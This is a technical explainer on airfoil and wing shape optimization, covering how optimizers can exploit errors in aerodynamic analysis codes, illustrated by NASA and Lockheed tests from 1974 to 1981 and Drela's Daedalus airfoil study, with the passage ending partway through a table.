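# Airfoil and wing optimizers that exploit the weaknesses of the analysis code

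## How a computer designs an airfoil, and where its judgement can fail

Aerodynamic shape optimization uses a computer to find the shape of a wing, or of another body in moving air, that performs best by a chosen measure. The usual measure is the least drag for a given amount of lift. An analysis code predicts the lift and drag of a shape at a given flight condition. An optimizer then changes the shape, runs the analysis code again, and keeps the changes that lower the predicted drag. Engineers have worked this way since the 1970s, most often on the airfoil, the cross-section of a wing.

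This loop never measures drag in real air. It selects the shape with the best predicted score, and a shape can score well because the analysis code is wrong about it. Engineers often say that an optimizer "exploits" its analysis code, but this is shorthand, since an optimizer has no aims and only changes the shape to improve the score. Understanding how this can produce a bad wing requires some aerodynamics.

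### Air over a wing

Air flowing past a wing pushes on it. The part of this force at right angles to the oncoming air is lift, and the part along the airflow is drag. Lift comes mostly from pressure, which falls over the upper surface as the air speeds up there. A larger angle of attack, the angle at which the airfoil meets the air, gives more lift until the flow breaks away from the surface. Engineers divide both forces by a standard quantity calculated from air density, speed and wing area to get the lift and drag coefficients. Differences in drag are small, so engineers usually measure drag in counts, each equal to a drag coefficient of 0.0001. A drag of 100 counts is ordinary for an airfoil. Engineers express positions and thicknesses as fractions of the chord, the length of the airfoil from nose to tail.

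Friction acts in the boundary layer, a thin layer of air next to the wing's skin. The air touching the skin does not move relative to it, and the speed rises across the layer to that of the flow outside. Near the nose the layer is usually laminar, meaning the air slides along smoothly and friction is low. Further back it becomes turbulent, and friction rises sharply. The position of this change, called transition, often determines a large share of the drag. It depends partly on the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous effects in the flow, which is low for small or slow wings. *To CFD or Not to CFD?*, a 2022 comparison of analysis codes by Adler, Gray and Martins, gives Reynolds numbers of 100,000 to 500,000 for radio-controlled aircraft and 5 to 20 million for commercial transports.

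Behind the thickest part of the airfoil, the air slows and the pressure rises towards the trailing edge. The slow air near the surface must move against this rise. If the rise is too steep, this air stops and reverses, and the flow separates from the surface, which increases drag and reduces lift. A turbulent boundary layer withstands a steeper rise than a laminar one, so keeping the layer laminar to reduce friction also brings it closer to separating. At low Reynolds numbers, a laminar layer often separates, turns turbulent and reattaches a little further back. The pocket underneath, called a separation bubble, adds drag.

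A wing flying at a Mach number of 0.75, meaning 75% of the speed of sound, can still have supersonic air over its upper surface. That supersonic region usually ends in a shock wave, a very thin front where the air slows abruptly and its pressure jumps. The shock causes wave drag. Mason (2006) explains in *Transonic Aerodynamics of Airfoils and Wings* that it also thickens the boundary layer behind it, which adds viscous drag. The combined drag rises steeply enough to limit the cruise speed of airliners. A designer can shape an airfoil so that the air slows without a shock, but according to Mason this usually works at only one combination of Mach number and lift.

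Bubbles and shocks are small, and they move when the flight condition changes. A slight change in the surface can weaken or remove them. Such changes account for much of the gain from optimization and much of the trouble with it.

### The optimization loop

The optimizer needs the shape as a list of numbers, and the adjustable ones are called design variables. Drela (1998), in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, built his shapes by adding sine waves to the surface of an existing airfoil, with one variable for the height of each wave. The first wave makes a single hump along the upper or lower side, and the fortieth makes forty alternating humps and hollows, so more variables allow finer surface detail. Adler and colleagues needed only broad trends from more than 500 optimizations, so they used just four shape coefficients for each side plus the angle of attack.

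In each round, the analysis code computes the drag of the current shape. The optimizer then needs the gradient, which lists how fast the drag would change with each variable. In the simplest method, finite differences, the optimizer changes one variable slightly, runs the code again, and divides the change in drag by the change in the variable. It repeats this for every variable, so one gradient with 100 variables takes 101 runs, including the run for the current shape. Jameson, in *Mathematics of Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, says the method's main disadvantage is that the computation grows with the number of variables.

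Jameson's *Aerodynamic Design via Control Theory* (1988) treats the surface as a control, meaning something an engineer can set, and applies the mathematics used to steer systems that obey differential equations. The procedure solves the flow equations once, then solves a second set, the adjoint equations, which are about as hard. The second solution shows how moving any point of the surface would affect the objective, so it gives the full gradient at once, and the computing time barely depends on the number of design variables. *Shaping Sustainable Aviation with CFD-Based Design Optimization* (Martins, Abdul-Kaiyoom and colleagues, 2024) describes combining such gradients with a gradient-based optimizer as the only way to handle computationally demanding simulations with hundreds or thousands of design variables.

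The optimizer takes a small step against the gradient g, changing the variables by −λg, where λ is a small positive number. To first order, the objective then changes by −λ(g·g), which is negative unless the gradient is already zero. The optimizer repeats the step until the drag stops falling. It has then reached a local minimum, a shape that no small change improves. Jameson's argument guarantees an improvement over the starting shape, but only in the drag that the code computes.

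Chen, Özkaya and colleagues (2025) write in *Adjoint-Based Aerodynamic Shape Optimization with a Manifold Constraint Learned by Diffusion Models* that adjoint methods compute gradients efficiently and accurately, but that using them to find the best shape still poses substantial challenges.

The last ingredient is the constraints, the conditions that every acceptable shape must meet. An engineer comparing car bodies for drag would never include one without room for passengers. Martins and Ning (2022) point out in *Numerical Models and Solvers*, a chapter of their textbook on design optimization, that an optimizer might flatten the car to zero height without a constraint on interior volume. Adler and colleagues held the lift fixed and started from the NACA 0012, a standard symmetrical airfoil. They required at least 85% of its cross-sectional area, 85% of its nose radius, and 25% of its thickness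 at every point. The area condition stands in for the wing's strength, and the nose radius for its behaviour at low speed and high lift. Because the optimizer computes neither, somebody has to think of these conditions beforehand.

### What each code leaves out

Analysis codes differ in how much of the real flow they represent. The table lists them from least to most complete.

| Code family | What it computes | What it omits or simplifies |
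|---|---|---|
| Potential flow | Frictionless flow without rotation | The boundary layer and separation; shocks only approximately right |
| Euler | Frictionless flow with proper shocks | The boundary layer and separation |
| Coupled codes (XFOIL, MSES) | Frictionless flow outside, a simplified boundary layer at the surface, transition | Large separated regions, which they treat crudely; in XFOIL, shocks too |
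| RANS | Time-averaged viscous flow everywhere | Individual eddies, for which a turbulence model stands in; often transition |
| Large-eddy simulation | The larger turbulent eddies as they move | The smallest eddies |

The potential-flow and Euler codes are inviscid, meaning they ignore friction. In two dimensions, a frictionless flow without shocks has no drag, so these codes can predict only an airfoil's wave drag. They also do not penalize a pressure rise so steep that a real boundary layer would separate.

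Potential-flow codes get even the shock somewhat wrong. Mason ran three inviscid codes on the NACA 0012 at Mach 0.75 and an angle of attack of 2 degrees. Two agreed closely, one using the full potential equation and the other a simplified version of it. The third, an Euler code, gave a weaker shock, further forward. Mason considers the Euler result the most accurate, because the potential equations give the wrong jump in flow properties across a shock and omit the loss of stagnation pressure (the pressure air reaches when it comes smoothly to rest). The other two codes shared this flaw, so their agreement was poor evidence that either was right.

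Coupled codes join an inviscid calculation to a set of boundary-layer equations. XFOIL, which Drela wrote with Harold Youngren, uses potential flow outside the boundary layer, with a compressibility correction that holds only until the local flow reaches the speed of sound. Drela's MSES uses the Euler equations instead, so it can handle shocks. Both codes predict transition from laminar to turbulent flow in the boundary layer.

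RANS codes solve time-averaged viscous equations for the whole flow, with an approximate model of turbulence. Jameson warned in 1988 that the results depend heavily on the choice of that model. RANS codes are the standard tool for transonic wings, but in their common form they treat the boundary layer as turbulent from the nose back, so they omit the transition that XFOIL includes with far less computation. A code that is more complete in general may therefore be less accurate in a particular case, and Adler and colleagues note that a coupled code may do better at moderate Reynolds numbers. Large-eddy simulation omits the least, but it needs so much computation that, as of their 2022 paper, it had been limited to optimizations with few variables and no gradients.

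### An error with a slope

Write x for the design variables and J for the quantity to minimize, here drag in counts. The prediction then splits into two parts:

J_code(x) = J_true(x) + e(x)

where e(x) is the code's error for the shape x. The optimizer minimizes the sum. It can do so by lowering the true drag, or by moving to shapes where e is negative and the code flatters the design. The loop contains no information that would separate the two.

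A code that underpredicts drag by the same amount for every shape, say 10 counts, still ranks the shapes correctly. An error that varies with the shape can mislead the optimizer, even if it is zero for the starting shape.

If an airfoil has one design variable, x, and its true drag is 100 + 50x² counts, the baseline shape, x = 0, is already the best possible. If the code's error is e = −20x, the code is exact at the baseline and would match a wind-tunnel test of that airfoil perfectly. But the optimizer minimizes 100 + 50x² − 20x, whose slope, 100x − 20, is zero at x = 0.2. There the code predicts 100 + 2 − 4 = 98 counts, a saving of 2 counts over the baseline, while the true drag is 102 counts, 2 more than the baseline.

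More variables make this worse. If the shape has ten variables, each with the same true drag penalty and the same error, the effects add up, and the code predicts 80 counts of drag for a shape that truly has 120. Real errors will rarely be this uniform, but each added variable is another direction in which the error may have a slope.

An imperfect code can still be useful. If the one-variable example starts from a poor shape at x = −1, where the true drag is 150 counts, the optimizer still ends at x = 0.2 with 102 counts, removing 48 of the 50 counts it could have removed. The error causes harm near the end, when little real improvement remains and the slope of e is as large as the slope of the true drag. Airfoils that experts have already refined by hand are roughly at this stage.

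In a second example, the optimizer follows no slope and only picks the shape with the lowest predicted drag from 100 candidates. Every candidate has a true drag of exactly 100 counts, and the code's errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 counts. The table in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives 5.015 standard deviations as the average distance between the highest and lowest of 100 normal samples. By symmetry, the lowest is on average about 2.5 standard deviations, or 7.5 counts, below the mean. The chosen shape therefore has an average predicted drag of about 92.5 counts, although its true drag is still 100.

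Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures for smaller sets of options. The average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations with three equal options and 1.54 with ten. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 counts, those overestimates would be about 2.6 and 4.6 counts. The false gain grows with the number of candidates, but more and more slowly.

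Ben-Haim also gives a short proof, restated here in terms of drag, that the effect does not depend on the bell curve. Let s be the shape with the lowest predicted drag and b the shape with the lowest true drag. The predicted drag of s is no higher than that of b, and its true drag is no lower. So the error for s, prediction minus truth, is no greater than the error for b. If the code is right on average for each shape, the error for b averages zero, because b is fixed before anyone runs the code. The error for s must then average zero or less.

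The example is deliberately harsh. When the shapes truly differ, the best one wins more often and the false gain shrinks. The false gain also shrinks when the errors are similar across shapes, as they tend to be when a single code analyses similar airfoils. Picking the winner was not a mistake here, as it was in the one-variable example, because no other shape was better. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) likewise points out in *The optimizer's curse* that a decision may be perfectly good even when the estimate of its value is too optimistic.

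### Three openings

An optimizer can produce a disappointing airfoil because the analysis code leaves out some of the physics or makes numerical errors, or because the optimizer never evaluated the airfoil at some of its operating conditions. One design can have all three problems, but each needs a different remedy.

Missing physics is a real effect that the analysis code does not represent, or represents crudely, such as separation in an Euler code or transition in an ordinary RANS code. Drawing on years of student projects, Mason (2017) writes in *Use of empirical/semi-empirical methods in computational design* that "Numerical optimization will find any weakness in your model and exploit it". His example is small-disturbance theory, a simplified form of potential flow, which can predict suction on the wing stronger than a perfect vacuum could supply unless the programmer adds a limit. An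 experienced designer may be able to allow for such gaps when drawing an airfoil by hand, but Adler and colleagues observe that an optimizer cannot, and will produce whichever shape scores best in the code it uses.

Numerical error is the difference between the code's output and the exact solution of the code's own equations. It comes from grids that are too coarse, iterations that stop too early, rounding and bugs. Mason describes how his group ran a well-known wave-drag program for a supersonic transport, varying only the wingspan and computing about 300 values. The curve looked fairly smooth on an ordinary plot, but it was jagged on one whose vertical axis covered only 0.00003, about a third of a drag count. An error that small wouldn't matter to an engineer, but finite differences magnify it. If the predicted drag is off by a tenth of a count in opposite directions at the two ends of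 a step of 0.01, the estimated slope is off by 20 counts per unit of x, as much as the error in the one-variable example. Mason's group avoided the problem by fitting a smooth curve through the results and optimizing on that.

Engineers check for numerical error and missing physics separately, and Martins and Ning call the two checks verification and validation. Verification tests whether the code solves its equations correctly. Validation compares the output with experiments and can reveal missing physics. A code may pass verification but fail validation, and refining the grid will then only bring its output closer to the exact solution of equations that leave out some of the physics.

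An unsampled condition is a flight condition that matters in use but at which the optimizer never evaluated the shape. A wing flies at a range of speeds and lift coefficients. If the optimizer receives the drag at only one Mach number and one lift coefficient, its objective does not reward good behaviour at any others. It may place a small feature exactly where a shock or a bubble sits at the sampled condition. At a neighbouring condition the shock or bubble has moved, and the drag is much higher. This can happen even if the code predicts the drag correctly at both conditions, because the optimizer never ran it at the second.

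The fault therefore lies in the problem formulation, because the engineer wanted low drag over a range of conditions but told the optimizer to minimize it at only one. The difference between those two objectives varies with the shape, as e(x) does, and can mislead the optimizer in the same way. However, a better analysis code will not reduce this difference, and verification and validation at the sampled condition will not detect it. Drela says of his own single-condition design that the optimization technique gave the correct answer and the deficiency was in the formulation of the problem. A forgotten constraint, like the missing passenger room in the flattened car, is also a fault in the formulation.

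The standard response is multipoint design, which minimizes a weighted sum of the drag at several flight conditions:

J(x) = w₁D(x, c₁) + w₂D(x, c₂) + …

Here D(x, c) is the drag of shape x at condition c, and the weights w set how much each condition counts. Someone has to choose the conditions and weights, and Drela found no reliable way to do so without prior experience of similar problems. The optimizer also doesn't evaluate drag between the chosen conditions. When Drela optimized the DAE-11, an airfoil for a human-powered aircraft, at one, two and six conditions, the resulting surfaces had one, two and six bumps respectively.

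## NASA's first optimized airfoils and their wind-tunnel tests, 1974 to 1981

Engineers first applied numerical optimization to aerodynamic shapes in 1968, using simple theories that did not suit transonic flow. *Aerodynamic Design Using Numerical Optimization* (Murman and Chapman, 1983) traces most of the later work to a study at NASA's Ames Research Center, *An Assessment of Airfoil Design by Numerical Optimization* (Hicks, Murman and Vanderplaats, 1974). That study coupled an optimizer called CONMIN to an inviscid code for small-disturbance theory, the simplified form of potential flow that Mason later used as his example of an exploitable model.

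### A nearly shock-free airfoil at Mach 0.8

The airfoils were symmetric and produced no lift. A polynomial with four or seven adjustable coefficients gave the thickness along the chord, and an added square-root term made the nose round. Most runs needed 50 to 150 flow calculations, which took one to three minutes on a CDC 7600 computer.

Hicks and colleagues first started the optimizer from an airfoil that another method had designed to be shock-free. After three trial changes, the optimizer returned the same shape. They then started from an arbitrary airfoil with 83 counts of wave drag at Mach 0.8. The results depended heavily on the constraints.

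| Constraints (seven variables) | Wave drag, counts | Resulting shape |
|---|---|---|
| Starting airfoil | 83 | Strong shock |
| None | About 0 | Thinner, with less area |
| Minimum area; 12.5% thickness at 41% of the chord | 2 | Practically shock-free, with more area |
| Minimum area; 12.5% thickness at 51% of the chord | 28 | Shock remains; about 9% more area |
| Minimum area; 12.5% thickness at 41% of the chord; limit on tail pressure | 8, nearly all from a blunted tail | Entire rear 55% reshaped |

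Moving the thickness constraint back by a tenth of the chord raised the optimized airfoil's drag from 2 counts to 28. Hicks and colleagues could not yet predict which constraints would lead to a shock-free airfoil from a given starting shape. They suspected that the drag either varied little over much of the design space or had several local minima.

Repeating the calculation for the 2-count airfoil on a finer mesh gave the same drag and almost the same pressures, so coarse-mesh error was probably small. Pressures computed with full-potential theory, which drops the small-disturbance approximation, agreed well with the small-disturbance results except for a weak shock near 65% of the chord. The airfoil was therefore not quite as shock-free as the optimizer's code indicated. Neither check could reveal anything about the boundary layer, because both theories leave it out.

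### Drag creep and a constraint at a second Mach number

Hicks and colleagues also computed the drag of the nearly shock-free airfoil at other speeds. The drag began to rise slightly at about Mach 0.76, below the design speed, and rose steeply above Mach 0.80. Engineers call the slow early rise drag creep. A wing with drag creep has extra drag when it flies somewhat slower than its design speed.

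The small-disturbance code predicted this behaviour, but the optimizer had evaluated the drag only at Mach 0.80. The engineers could therefore fix the problem without a better code. They added a constraint that the drag must rise by less than 15 counts between Mach 0.80 and 0.81. The new airfoil had a weak shock near mid-chord and the same computed drag at Mach 0.80 as the old one, but it enclosed about 4% less area.

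That constraint acted on the steep drag rise above the design speed but affected the drag creep below it only indirectly, if at all. In *Application of Numerical Optimization to the Design of Supercritical Airfoils without Drag-Creep*, Hicks and Vanderplaats (1977) addressed the creep by minimizing drag at the design Mach number while limiting it at a second one. This produced low-drag airfoils without the creep. The second flow calculation doubled the computing time, which they considered worthwhile. They also introduced better shape functions, which let the optimizer reach a wider range of airfoils.

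Johnson and Hicks (1979), in *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils*, compared a starting airfoil with one optimized at a single condition and another optimized at two. They reached the same conclusion about drag creep and added measurements from the 2- by 2-foot wind tunnel at Ames to their calculations. Later multipoint methods optimized airfoils at more conditions.

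By 1975 the NASA group no longer treated shock-free flow as the obvious goal. In *Airfoil Section Drag Reduction at Transonic Speeds by Numerical Optimization* (1975), a paper on lifting airfoils, Hicks, Vanderplaats and colleagues found shock-free sections difficult to obtain with their four design variables. They thought this might not matter much, because shock-free sections often perform worse away from the design condition than sections with a weak shock.

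### Rules of thumb for separation

Adding a limit at a second Mach number does not guard against separation, because an inviscid code does not predict separation at any Mach number. An optimizer using such a code can weaken a shock by moving the pressure rise to the rear of the airfoil, where it may cause a real boundary layer to separate.

The 1974 study limited the pressure near the airfoil's tail, which partly made up for the lack of a boundary layer in the analysis. Engineers describe pressure by a coefficient that is zero at the pressure of the undisturbed air and positive above it. A high value at the tail means that the air has moved against a large pressure rise. Hicks and colleagues capped the coefficient at 0.2 over the rear part of the airfoil where the flow was subsonic, because experiments had shown that this was about the highest value the trailing edge reached when the flow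 stayed attached.

With the cap, the optimizer changed only the rear 55% of the airfoil, whereas without it most of the changes had been to the front half. However, the cap limits only the pressure reached, and a boundary layer also responds to how abruptly the pressure rises. The engineers applied the cap in one run, but the nearly shock-free airfoil came from another run without it.

For the lifting airfoils of 1975, Hicks and colleagues used a full-potential code, again without friction, and examined the boundary layer afterwards. They calculated the displacement thickness, which is the distance by which the slow air near the surface pushes the outer flow away, added it to the airfoil, and recomputed the flow. One optimized airfoil, about 13% thick, had roughly a quarter of the original's drag at Mach 0.7 in the inviscid calculation. The saving was smaller, though still substantial, when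 they included the boundary layer, so the inviscid code had overestimated the benefit, at least by the standard of the more complete calculation.

They also checked the Mach number just ahead of each shock. It was no more than about 1.2, which they considered low enough to prevent the shock from separating the boundary layer. They wrote that only a wind-tunnel test could determine how one of the designs would behave at low speed and high lift.

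The analysis inside the optimization loop could also include friction. Murman and Chapman describe a 1974 study by Parsons, Goodson and Goldschmied of underwater bodies, where shock waves do not arise. Its analysis combined potential flow with a boundary-layer calculation and a prediction of transition. With nine design variables, the optimizer produced a body with about 30% less drag than a well-known low-drag shape called the Dolphin. The new shape reduced drag by delaying transition and avoiding separation, and an inviscid code could not have calculated the benefit of either.

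### The C-141 airfoil in the wind tunnel

The most informative test of the period came from Lockheed-Georgia. In *Analysis of a theoretically optimized transonic airfoil* (1978), Lores, Burdges and Shrewsbury used an inviscid full-potential code to redesign the whole upper surface of a conventional airfoil. They compared the new airfoil's wind-tunnel performance with that of the original and of another redesign, in which the optimizer had changed only the nose.

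According to Murman and Chapman, the original was the C-141's airfoil, and both redesigns were meant to reduce drag at a cruise Mach number of 0.74. In the nose redesign, the optimizer could change only the first 12% of the upper surface. In the full redesign, it had to keep the original's maximum thickness and nose bluntness, and approximately its lift. The engineers also guarded against drag creep by limiting the wave drag at Mach 0.72 to 20 counts.

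The nose redesign worked, and Lockheed's engineers thought from the tunnel data that it may have improved cruise efficiency, measured as Mach number times lift-to-drag ratio, by 7%. They also reported a 25% saving in engineering hours compared with trial and error.

The full redesign had more drag in the wind tunnel than the original airfoil. Lores and colleagues described the result more mildly, writing that the redesign "did not produce all of the expected performance improvements".

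They then compared the measurements with a full-potential code with a viscosity correction. The code predicted the original airfoil's aerodynamics fairly well but failed to predict the full redesign's drag accurately. Because the drag was wrong even with some account of the boundary layer, the use of an inviscid code does not fully explain the failure.

This matches the one-variable example in the previous section, where the code was exact only at the baseline. An engineer who had validated the viscosity-corrected code on the original C-141 airfoil would reasonably have trusted it. Murman and Chapman conclude that "design by optimization is no good unless the CFD codes have been thoroughly validated" (CFD is computational fluid dynamics). The advice is sound, but the C-141 case shows that it is hard to follow, because the validation needs to cover shapes like the one the optimizer will produce,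 and nobody has that shape beforehand.

The limit at Mach 0.72 could not have prevented the failure either, because the optimizer checked it with the same inviscid code. Any physics missing from that code affected the constraint as well as the objective.

Murman and Chapman blame the result on the code's inability to model viscous effects. The success of the nose redesign fits this explanation, because they consider viscous effects negligible near the nose, whereas the boundary layer is much thicker over the rear of the airfoil. But the full redesign also gave the optimizer far more freedom, which alone would have given it more opportunity to exploit any other error in the code. The tunnel tests covered only one airfoil of each kind, so they can't fully separate the two explanations. The viscous one seems more likely, because engineers already knew that the theory was weak on viscous effects.

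A code can also lose some accuracy on a new shape without an optimizer. Hicks, Mendoza and Bandettini (1975), in *Effects of Forward Contour Modification on the Aerodynamic Characteristics*, reshaped the front of a standard NACA airfoil by hand to increase its maximum lift. They redrew the contour six or seven times for each design and computed the pressures after each change. In low-speed tunnel tests, both new airfoils gave about 30% more maximum lift. The theory predicted the lift and pitching moment of the original slightly better than those of the new airfoils, and it overestimated the drag of all three. The loss of accuracy was small and did not harm the design goal, unlike in the C-141 test.

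### Designing to a target pressure

Lockheed-Georgia's next project left computed drag out of the objective. Srokowski, Lores and Weed (1981), in *Numerical Aircraft Design Using 3-D Transonic Analysis with Optimization*, describe a new wing for a more efficient version of the C-141, which they designed for the US Air Force. They considered computed drag too inaccurate to optimize. Instead, engineers chose the pressures they wanted along the wing, and the optimizer minimized the root-mean-square difference between these and the computed pressures:

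J = √[ Σ(Cₚ − Cₚ,target)² / N ]

Here Cₚ is the pressure coefficient at a point and N is the number of points. A low score now meant that a shape's pressures closely matched those an experienced engineer had judged workable, so the engineer's knowledge of boundary layers could make up for some of what the code omitted. Underestimating a shape's drag did not improve its score.

The code could still predict the wrong pressures. Lockheed first designed the wing with an extended small-disturbance code, and the result seemed to match the target well. Its engineers then analysed the finished shape with both that code and a full-potential code, and the results disagreed completely. They assumed that the full-potential results were right and concluded that the small-disturbance code "entirely mispredicts" the flow around the wing's leading edge.

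Lockheed repeated the optimization with the full-potential code and adjusted the result with simpler methods. The two codes agreed well on this second wing. The small-disturbance code was thus adequate for the second wing, although it had been badly wrong about the first, which was optimized with it. Comparing the codes on the second wing alone would have made the small-disturbance code look like a safe substitute that needed less computing. Lockheed had some warning, since the small-disturbance code had already predicted the pressures near the leading edge of the existing C-141 wing poorly.

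The second wing was tested in Lockheed's tunnel as a small half-span model. The engineers wanted the steep drag rise to begin no lower than Mach 0.80 at a lift coefficient of 0.60, but it began at a lower Mach number. They lowered the design point to Mach 0.78 and a lift coefficient of 0.56, where they considered the performance very satisfactory.

Srokowski and colleagues blamed the miss partly on the boundary layer in the cove, a hollow under the rear of the wing. The measured pressures there had the pattern typical of separated flow, which their code did not account for. They also blamed the wind-tunnel model, a long, thin wing that twisted under load. Calculations with the wing's measured shape and estimated twist agreed better with the experiment. In some runs, the lift calculated from the surface pressures also differed by 10 to 12% from the lift measured by the force balance, and the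 engineers could explain only part of the gap.

Even so, the method saved labour. Lockheed used it to design another transport wing in 420 working hours, compared with 2,196 for an earlier wing designed with older methods. After counting the extra computer time, the company estimated a saving of 40%. Its engineers still reviewed every boundary-layer calculation and usually smoothed the final wing once or twice. They did not think their predictions of separation and transition were reliable enough for "hands-off design".

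Two wings designed for the A-7, a US attack aircraft, had better results. Murman and Chapman report that the optimizer adjusted 120 variables, one section of the wing at a time, to match target pressures based partly on tunnel tests of airfoils. Both wings were meant to keep the existing wing's drag-rise Mach number, the speed at which drag starts to rise steeply. The first was to be 71% thicker than the existing wing. The second was to be 28% thicker and have 25% less induced drag, the drag a finite wing creates by producing lift. According to *Application of numerical optimization to the design of wings*, tests in the 11-foot tunnel at Ames showed that the designs met all their performance goals.

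### Where potential-flow codes matched experiment

Hicks's *Overview of Advanced Wing Design* compares wing pressures computed by several potential-flow codes with measured pressures. The best match came from the simplest case, a swept wing mounted alone on the tunnel wall and tested at Mach 0.8. The calculation used FLO22, a full-potential code for an isolated wing, with a boundary-layer correction.

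The same isolated-wing code did worse on an A-7 model at Mach 0.85, placing the shock too far forward at every station along the span. A code that included the fuselage gave the right shock position and strength, but its pressures oscillated near the wing root. The model's wing was 12% thick, like the first optimized A-7 wing, and was probably that wing. If so, the design met its goals even though the isolated-wing code misplaced the shock. For a business jet with engines on the fuselage, another calculation correctly predicted the direction of the engines' effect on the wing but underestimated its size.

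Hicks (1981), in *Transonic Wing Design Using Potential-Flow Codes*, found that the isolated-wing code agreed better with experiment in some cases than more complete codes that included the fuselage. Errors that happen to cancel can produce this kind of result, and an optimizer that changes the shape may easily stop them from canceling.

Hicks also found that boundary-layer corrections had only moderate effects on the agreement, and that on one isolated wing the bending and twisting of the model mattered more. This is compatible with the C-141 result because Hicks was comparing pressures, while the C-141 failure concerned drag. Drag is friction plus a small difference between large forward and backward pressure forces, so a modest error in the pressures can cause a large error in the drag.

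### Optimizers that stopped early

Some of these early designs could have been improved further, even according to the analysis code used to produce them. In the 1974 study, Hicks and colleagues started one run from the NACA 0012 airfoil, which had 57 counts of wave drag, and the optimizer stopped at 24. After they changed a tolerance setting in the optimizer, it reached 7 counts on the same problem.

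In *Improved Method for Transonic Airfoil Design-by-Optimization* (1983), Kennelly tested this weakness on problems with known answers. The optimizer had to recover an airfoil from its pressure distribution, so a perfect solution would bring the objective almost to zero. Kennelly compared CONMIN with a quasi-Newton method, which uses successive gradients to estimate how the objective curves. He ran the simplest problem, which had five variables, in eight versions that differed only in how the variables were scaled. CONMIN found a fairly good match in one version, while the quasi-Newton method solved all eight.

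The new program also set its finite-difference steps to suit the precision of the flow code, which reduces the magnified numerical error described in the previous section. The flow calculation still sometimes failed to converge, or the objective jumped, and Kennelly suspected that the flow equations had more than one solution for the same airfoil. Other researchers had already shown that this can happen in transonic potential flow.

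Kennelly wrote that one of the two programs improved designs, while the other found optimal ones. He added that the value of an optimal design depends on the problem posed and on the analysis program. If the analysis program is flawed, stopping the optimizer early can produce a better design. In the one-variable example, an optimizer that starts from the poor shape passes the shape that is actually best before it reaches the code's minimum.

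## The Daedalus airfoil: one bump for each sampled condition

Hicks and colleagues used only four or seven shape variables in 1974, partly because finite-difference gradients required more computation for each added variable. By the 1990s, better gradient methods and faster computers had largely removed this limit. In the 1998 study, Drela started from the DAE-11 and tested the expectation that an optimizer with enough variables would find the best airfoil.

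The DAE-11 was an airfoil for *Daedalus*, a human-powered aircraft built at MIT to fly from Crete towards mainland Greece. Drela's *Low-Reynolds-Number Airfoil Design for the M.I.T. Daedalus Prototype* (1988) describes the demands on the wing. A good athlete can sustain about 3 watts per kilogram of body weight, so the aircraft needed at least 40 times as much lift as drag. On the prototype, the *Light Eagle*, the drag of the wing's airfoil sections, called profile drag, made up 40% of the total.

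Drela had designed the DAE-11 in 1987 without an optimizer. The traditional tools were direct changes to the geometry and inverse design, in which an engineer specifies the pressures and a code finds the shape. The 1998 optimizer therefore started from an airfoil that an expert had already refined.

In 1988 Drela wrote that formal optimization "usually turns out to be nearly useless in practice". Designers could not put reliable numbers on requirements such as ease of manufacture or tolerance to dirt, and optimizing the 100 or so coordinates of an airfoil took too much computation. Ten years later the amount of computation was no longer a serious obstacle, at least for one flight condition.

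### The code, the variables and the constraints

MSES treats the outer flow, the boundary layer and the coupling between them as one system of equations, R(U) = 0, where U contains all the flow unknowns. It solves the system by Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces the equations with a linear approximation. The coefficients of that approximation form a large matrix, ∂R/∂U. Once the flow has converged, the program uses the same matrix to calculate how the flow responds to each design variable Gₖ:

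∂U/∂Gₖ = −[∂R/∂U]⁻¹ ∂R/∂Gₖ

Factoring the matrix takes the most computation, and MSES has already done that to find the flow. Each additional variable adds very little work, so a modest workstation of the time could handle hundreds.

A second program, LINDOP, used these sensitivities to choose the next shape. It also displayed the predicted effects at every sampled condition, so an engineer could anticipate problems. The search stopped when it could no longer reduce the drag by more than about half a count. Reaching that point usually took several times as many steps as there were free variables.

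The design variables were the heights of sine waves, as described earlier. At a distance s along a side of length L, the surface moved outwards by

Δn(s) = Σ (Gₖ/k) sin(kπs/L)

Dividing by k gives every wave the same maximum slope. In theory this does not affect the best shape, but it greatly improved the search.

In the first run, Drela used 40 variables and fixed only the lift. The airfoil became very thin, its trailing edge turned inwards, and the shape was soon physically impossible. Drela needed several more attempts to find a suitable set of constraints.

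| Quantity held fixed | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lift coefficient | 1.25 | Matches the design flight condition |
| Pitching moment coefficient | −0.133 | Limits the twisting load, which adds structural weight |
| Thickness at 33% of the chord | 12.8% of the chord | Leaves room for the main spar |
| Thickness at 90% of the chord | 1.4% of the chord | Leaves room for the rear spar |
| Trailing-edge angle | 6.25° | Keeps the edge practical to build |
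| Leading-edge angle | 180° | Prevents a sharp, chisel-like nose |

Drela had not foreseen the need for the moment constraint, which arose because the optimizer kept making the moment more negative. Adjusting the angle of attack satisfied the lift constraint, and each of the other five constraints removed one shape variable. The variable counts below include only the variables left free.

### One, two and six conditions

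Drela first minimized the drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25, with 5, 10, 20 and 40 free variables. Both the shape and the drag converged as the number of variables grew, which suggests that the 40-variable airfoil was close to a true minimum, at least a local one.

The size of the saving is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. It reports a fall in drag coefficient from 0.0994 to 0.0836 and calls this 13%, but the fall is 15.9%. Both values are also about ten times too large for the paper's plot, whose axis runs from 0.0080 to 0.0100. The decimal points are almost certainly misplaced, and the intended values were probably 0.00994 and 0.00836, or about 99 and 84 counts. The 1988 paper supports this, since it lists about 106 counts for an earlier *Daedalus* airfoil at a similar lift coefficient. Moving the decimal points doesn't change the percentage, so either the 13% or one of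 the drag values must also be wrong.

Drela then calculated the drag over a range of lift coefficients. The more variables the optimizer had, the narrower the range in which its airfoil beat the DAE-11. With 40 variables, the drag curve had a sharp point at a lift coefficient of 1.25, and the useful range had shrunk almost to nothing. Adding variables had made the airfoil considerably worse for practical use.

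The next two runs sampled more of the aircraft's expected operating range, which extended from about 1.0 to 1.5.

| Run | Sampled lift coefficients | Weights | Free variables needed | Drag compared with the DAE-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-point | 1.25 | 1 | 40 | Much lower at 1.25, higher on either side |
| Two-point | 1.0, 1.5 | 1/3, 2/3 | 60 | Low near both points, with a clear penalty away from them |
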